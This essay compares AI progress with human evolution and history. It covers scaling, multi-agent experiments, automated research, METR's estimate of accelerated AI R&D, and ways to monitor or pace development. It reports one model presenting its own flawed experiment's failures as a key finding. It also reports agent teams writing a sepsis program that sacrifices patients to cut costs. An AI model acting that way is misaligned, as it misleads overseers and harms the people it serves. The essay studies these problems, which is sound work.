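AI developers can build larger systems, train them on more of what people know and teach them better ways to reason, all in the same year. In humans, these improvements came at very different times. Human brains have not grown since people began to farm, and doctors were still bleeding patients thousands of years after people learned to write.

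### Size and design

For larger brains to evolve, their owners had to leave more descendants in spite of famine, predators and difficult births. A larger AI model needs only a developer willing to pay for the chips and electricity. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about this many arithmetic operations:

*6 × weights × pieces of text*

The cost of training a model rises roughly in line with the number of operations, so doubling both the weights and the text costs about four times as much. A model with a trillion weights that learns from 17 trillion pieces of text, each a short word or part of a longer one, needs about 10^26 operations. If a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, as Yudkowsky's figures imply, it would take about 320 years to perform that many. But the figure for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so the comparison is very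 rough.

Size seems to explain less of recent AI progress than design does. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in AI abilities in recent years. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, though Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of them. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research.

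*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress to algorithms. Algorithms and computing power multiply each other's effects, so if the two together made training 100 times as effective, a 70 percent share would mean a 25-fold gain from algorithms and a fourfold gain from computing power.

This fits Yudkowsky's view that better wiring mattered more than larger brains. The evidence is much better for AI than for hominins, because developers can train an old design and a new one with the same computing power and compare the results, while skulls preserve only a brain's size.

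Even so, there may be no single right way to divide the credit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many design improvements help large models more than small ones. In the paper's made-up example, a new design has the same effect as multiplying computing power by 1.1 in a small training run and by four in a run 100,000 times larger. Similarly, the compact packing of primate neurons saves little space in a tiny brain and a great deal in ours.

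Some algorithmic gains also resemble better methods of reasoning more than better brain wiring. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of many tests grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also credits these reasoning models for faster progress on three of the four measures it examined.

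### Learning from people and from other AI systems

The 17 trillion pieces of text in the training example come to about 68 trillion bits, roughly 110,000 times what a child hears by age 18, at 13 bits a second. Models need so much text partly because they learn far less from each sentence than a child does. It also gives them some knowledge of almost every subject that people have written about.

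AI systems therefore start with much of what human culture has accumulated. They would have cumulative culture of their own if they could also build on one another's discoveries. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small programs that learn by trial and error could do this. In one task, a program had to work out the order in which to visit goals on a grid, although it could see only the nine squares in front of it. In another, it had to find a short route between cities without knowing where all of them were.

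Each new agent could watch the best one from the previous generation, but less and less often, and had to act without help in its last trial. Later generations did better than a single agent with the same total experience (for example, four generations with 1,000 steps each would be compared with one agent that had 4,000). A likely reason is that an agent that has found a mediocre solution tends to keep using it, much as chimpanzees do, while a new agent can copy the good parts and try something else.

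The researchers had to arrange for this to happen. They trained the agents with a teacher that made mistakes, so that the agents learned not to copy everything. They also picked the best agent for the next generation to watch, whereas early hominins had to work out for themselves who was worth copying.

Newer experiments use language models. In *TerraLingua* (2026), groups of agents built a connected body of work only when they could reuse and extend what earlier agents had made. When they could pass on ideas only in messages, the chains of influence stayed short and fragmented. This resembles the difference between speech and writing. However, another language model judged which works descended from which, and a long line of descent doesn't show that the later works were better.

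In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) tested three agents that had no memory between turns, only messages and a shared text store that steadily decayed. Without being told to, the agents preserved their records by reading and rewriting them, and worked out ways to manage the store. People took hundreds of thousands of years to start keeping written records, but the agents didn't have to invent the idea because they had presumably read about archives in their training text.

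### When teams help and when they don't

Large teams of agents have done mathematical work that would have taken people years. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The company Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Both teams were translating proofs that people had already found into a form that a computer can check. According to *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), OpenAI also used a large number of agents for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

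*Worse Together* is mainly about how teams fail. Paliskara and colleagues gave several users an agent each and made the agents compete for something the users had to share. They compared these teams with a single agent that served all the users. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | Team | Team after a fix |
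|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent in groups of four and eight |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Teams often failed even when they had the information they needed. At the clinic, facts about some urgent patients arrived over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to get such a patient an appointment in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The researchers fixed this by telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on what it heard from any caller, and to make the booking before the call ended. For the computing budget, the researchers added a team leader. Without one, many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent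 in teams of 16.

Teams can also go wrong when all the agents have the same goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average to at least $1,445 even with no false alarms.

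A single agent usually put safety first, while a team of eight programmers and a manager, all running on the same model, more often saved money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Claude Opus 4.1, the difference was about five points. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. More capable models therefore don't reliably make teams safer or less safe.

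Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference fell to four points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving every agent a written safety document closed the gap. The explanation worked less well for the news task, and the researchers tested only Claude models.

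Another weakness of identical copies is that they tend to make the same choice. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had nine jobs to place, with room for six at option A and two at option B. When the agents shared a record of an earlier success, they all chose A in each of 24 runs, so they finished six jobs of a possible eight. The researchers also tried giving each agent a private random number, sending those with a number below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. If nine agents follow this rule, they finish about 7.4 jobs on average. Human groups get some of this variety without such a rule, because people differ.

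Proof-writing suits teams unusually well because a program checks every step. If one agent makes a mistake or leaves a gap, the proof fails, and someone has to repair it. The sepsis team had no comparable check to show that its program would let patients die.

### Research with and without a checker

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to finish, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Doctors had made a similar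 mistake when they took the failure of spoiled lime juice as evidence against citrus.

The next round included newer models, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. By Deutsch's account of progress, this preference is a serious weakness, because someone who can't recognise a better answer can't improve through criticism. But Epoch AI is one small organisation, and its standards may not be typical.

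The same year's mathematics, by contrast, shows that AI systems can have original ideas, though their results are uneven. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* is mostly about a simple question that Claude Fable got wrong, but it also mentions that the model had settled another well-known problem, the Jacobian conjecture.

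One reason may be that mathematicians can tell quickly whether a proof works. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10 percent chance of being right. Twenty independent attempts then have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one right answer, and a checker can identify it. Without a checker, a random pick from the 20 would still be right only 10 percent of the time. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Those successes would have been much harder to find in a field without a reliable test.

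So current AI may speed up a field most where people already have good ways to catch mistakes. Researchers could extend this speedup by inventing better tests, as Holst and Frølich did for scurvy when they switched to guinea pigs. But even if an AI quickly suggested diets to test, researchers would still have to wait for the disease to develop in the animals.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research has many tests that computers can run, so AI is likely to help with it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much it helps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

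Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on an index of test scores was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

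Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, saying that this information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR's judgment deserves some weight because it took no payment and was free to say what kind of evidence was missing. But readers have to trust METR on the points that matter most for predicting future progress.

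The phrase "twice as fast" also makes sense only if each point on the index is an equal step. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property. A ten-point gain on a test may be easy at one level and very hard at another, whereas ten degrees of warming is the same amount at any temperature.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Let *a* be their usual share of progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve

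*(1 + a)/a*

times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which means that the researchers' work has to increase by the square of this number.

| Algorithms' usual share of progress | How much faster algorithms must improve | How much more research work this takes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 times | 9.0 times |
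| 60% | 2.7 times | 7.1 times |
| 80% | 2.3 times | 5.1 times |

Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, though people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. This is better than having ten times as many researchers, because some steps have to be done in order.

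Many observers had expected much less. *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated the speed-up from AI at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not surprised by the result and thinks those who were surprised had misjudged the trend.

The loop resembles the one Kremer described between population and ideas. That loop was slow because children had to grow up before they could contribute ideas, and it weakened when richer families had fewer children. In AI, a better model can start helping with research as soon as it is ready. But the loop speeds up only if each improvement helps research more than using up the easy ideas slows it down.

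Suppose that each doubling of AI ability makes research twice as fast but the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. Each doubling then takes 75 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the later ones would fit into the following three years, unless something else slowed progress. If each doubling instead made the next 2.5 times as hard, each would take 25 percent longer than the one before, and progress would slow down. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic withheld the details.

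### A century of progress in a decade?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by a few percent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do has been growing many times over. Once AI can do most research, they expect total research effort to grow at closer to the AI rate. They accept that experiments and factories would slow progress, but doubt that these would cancel out such a large increase.

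If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, the six years and eight months between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to eight months. Governments would have about a tenth of the time to understand each new technology and agree on rules for it, though AI might help them think faster too.

METR's figure does not come close to confirming this forecast. A doubling in the pace of AI progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence of faster progress in medicine or energy, and even if all technology moved twice as fast, a century's progress would still take 50 years. The forecast depends on the acceleration continuing and spreading to work that involves patients, metals and building sites.

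In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that people today have much the same biology as people before technology but vastly more power over their surroundings. They attribute that power to knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so as it improves, people who use it will become more capable too. On this view, people facing a clever machine would have powerful tools of their own, unlike chimpanzees facing humans.

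They also expect AI to change the economy slowly, over decades. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they first had to redesign buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have good reasons to be slower still.

This account of human power fits the second jump well. Its weakest point is assuming that people will have the same tools as the AI systems they need to control. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with far more computing power. A hospital's caution also does not slow a company that uses AI for its own research, where few rules apply and the developers are the customers.

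AI is also quickly getting better at paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which AI agents try to complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When the test came out, the best agent did 2.5 percent of the projects at least as well as a paid professional. Claude Fable 5 later managed 15.8 percent. It still failed the rest, and a client who has to check and repair most of the results may not save much by using it. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about slow adoption even while test scores rise quickly.

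### Time to correct a dangerous system

If developers discover a dangerous flaw in a model and need six months to understand and fix it, the amount of change they have to keep up with depends on how fast AI progresses in that time.

| Pace of progress | Progress during the fix, measured at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 6 months |
| 1.4 times, METR's figure for all developers | 8 months |
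| 1.9 times, METR's figure for Anthropic | 11 months |
| 10 times, as in a century per decade | 5 years |

At METR's rates, developers have less time but could still learn from one model before a very different one arrives. At ten times the old pace, a fix designed for one system might be useless by the time it was ready. If the acceleration compounds as Cotra fears, a simple extrapolation gives AI far beyond human level within a year, and people may have only one or two chances to correct it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, regulators and companies would have decades to respond to accidents and misuse, as they did with earlier technologies.

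Because algorithms matter, dangerous progress is also harder to see from outside. Governments can count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses, but a better algorithm may need no new hardware. backslashN sees Anthropic's modest use of computing power as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters.

One alternative is to monitor the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes shared measures of this kind but warns that prediction alone has drawbacks as a limit, because it does not reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A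 model could therefore become much better at research without getting closer to the limit.

Shared weights could make corrections faster, since a developer can replace every copy of a model with a repaired one, whereas changing the habits of a profession can take a generation. Until the developer does this, every copy has the same flaw. The sepsis experiment shows that a model can behave well alone and badly in a team, so developers also need to test models in teams, which takes more time.

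Developers could also slow down to give themselves that time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and studying safety, with outside auditors checking the split. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.
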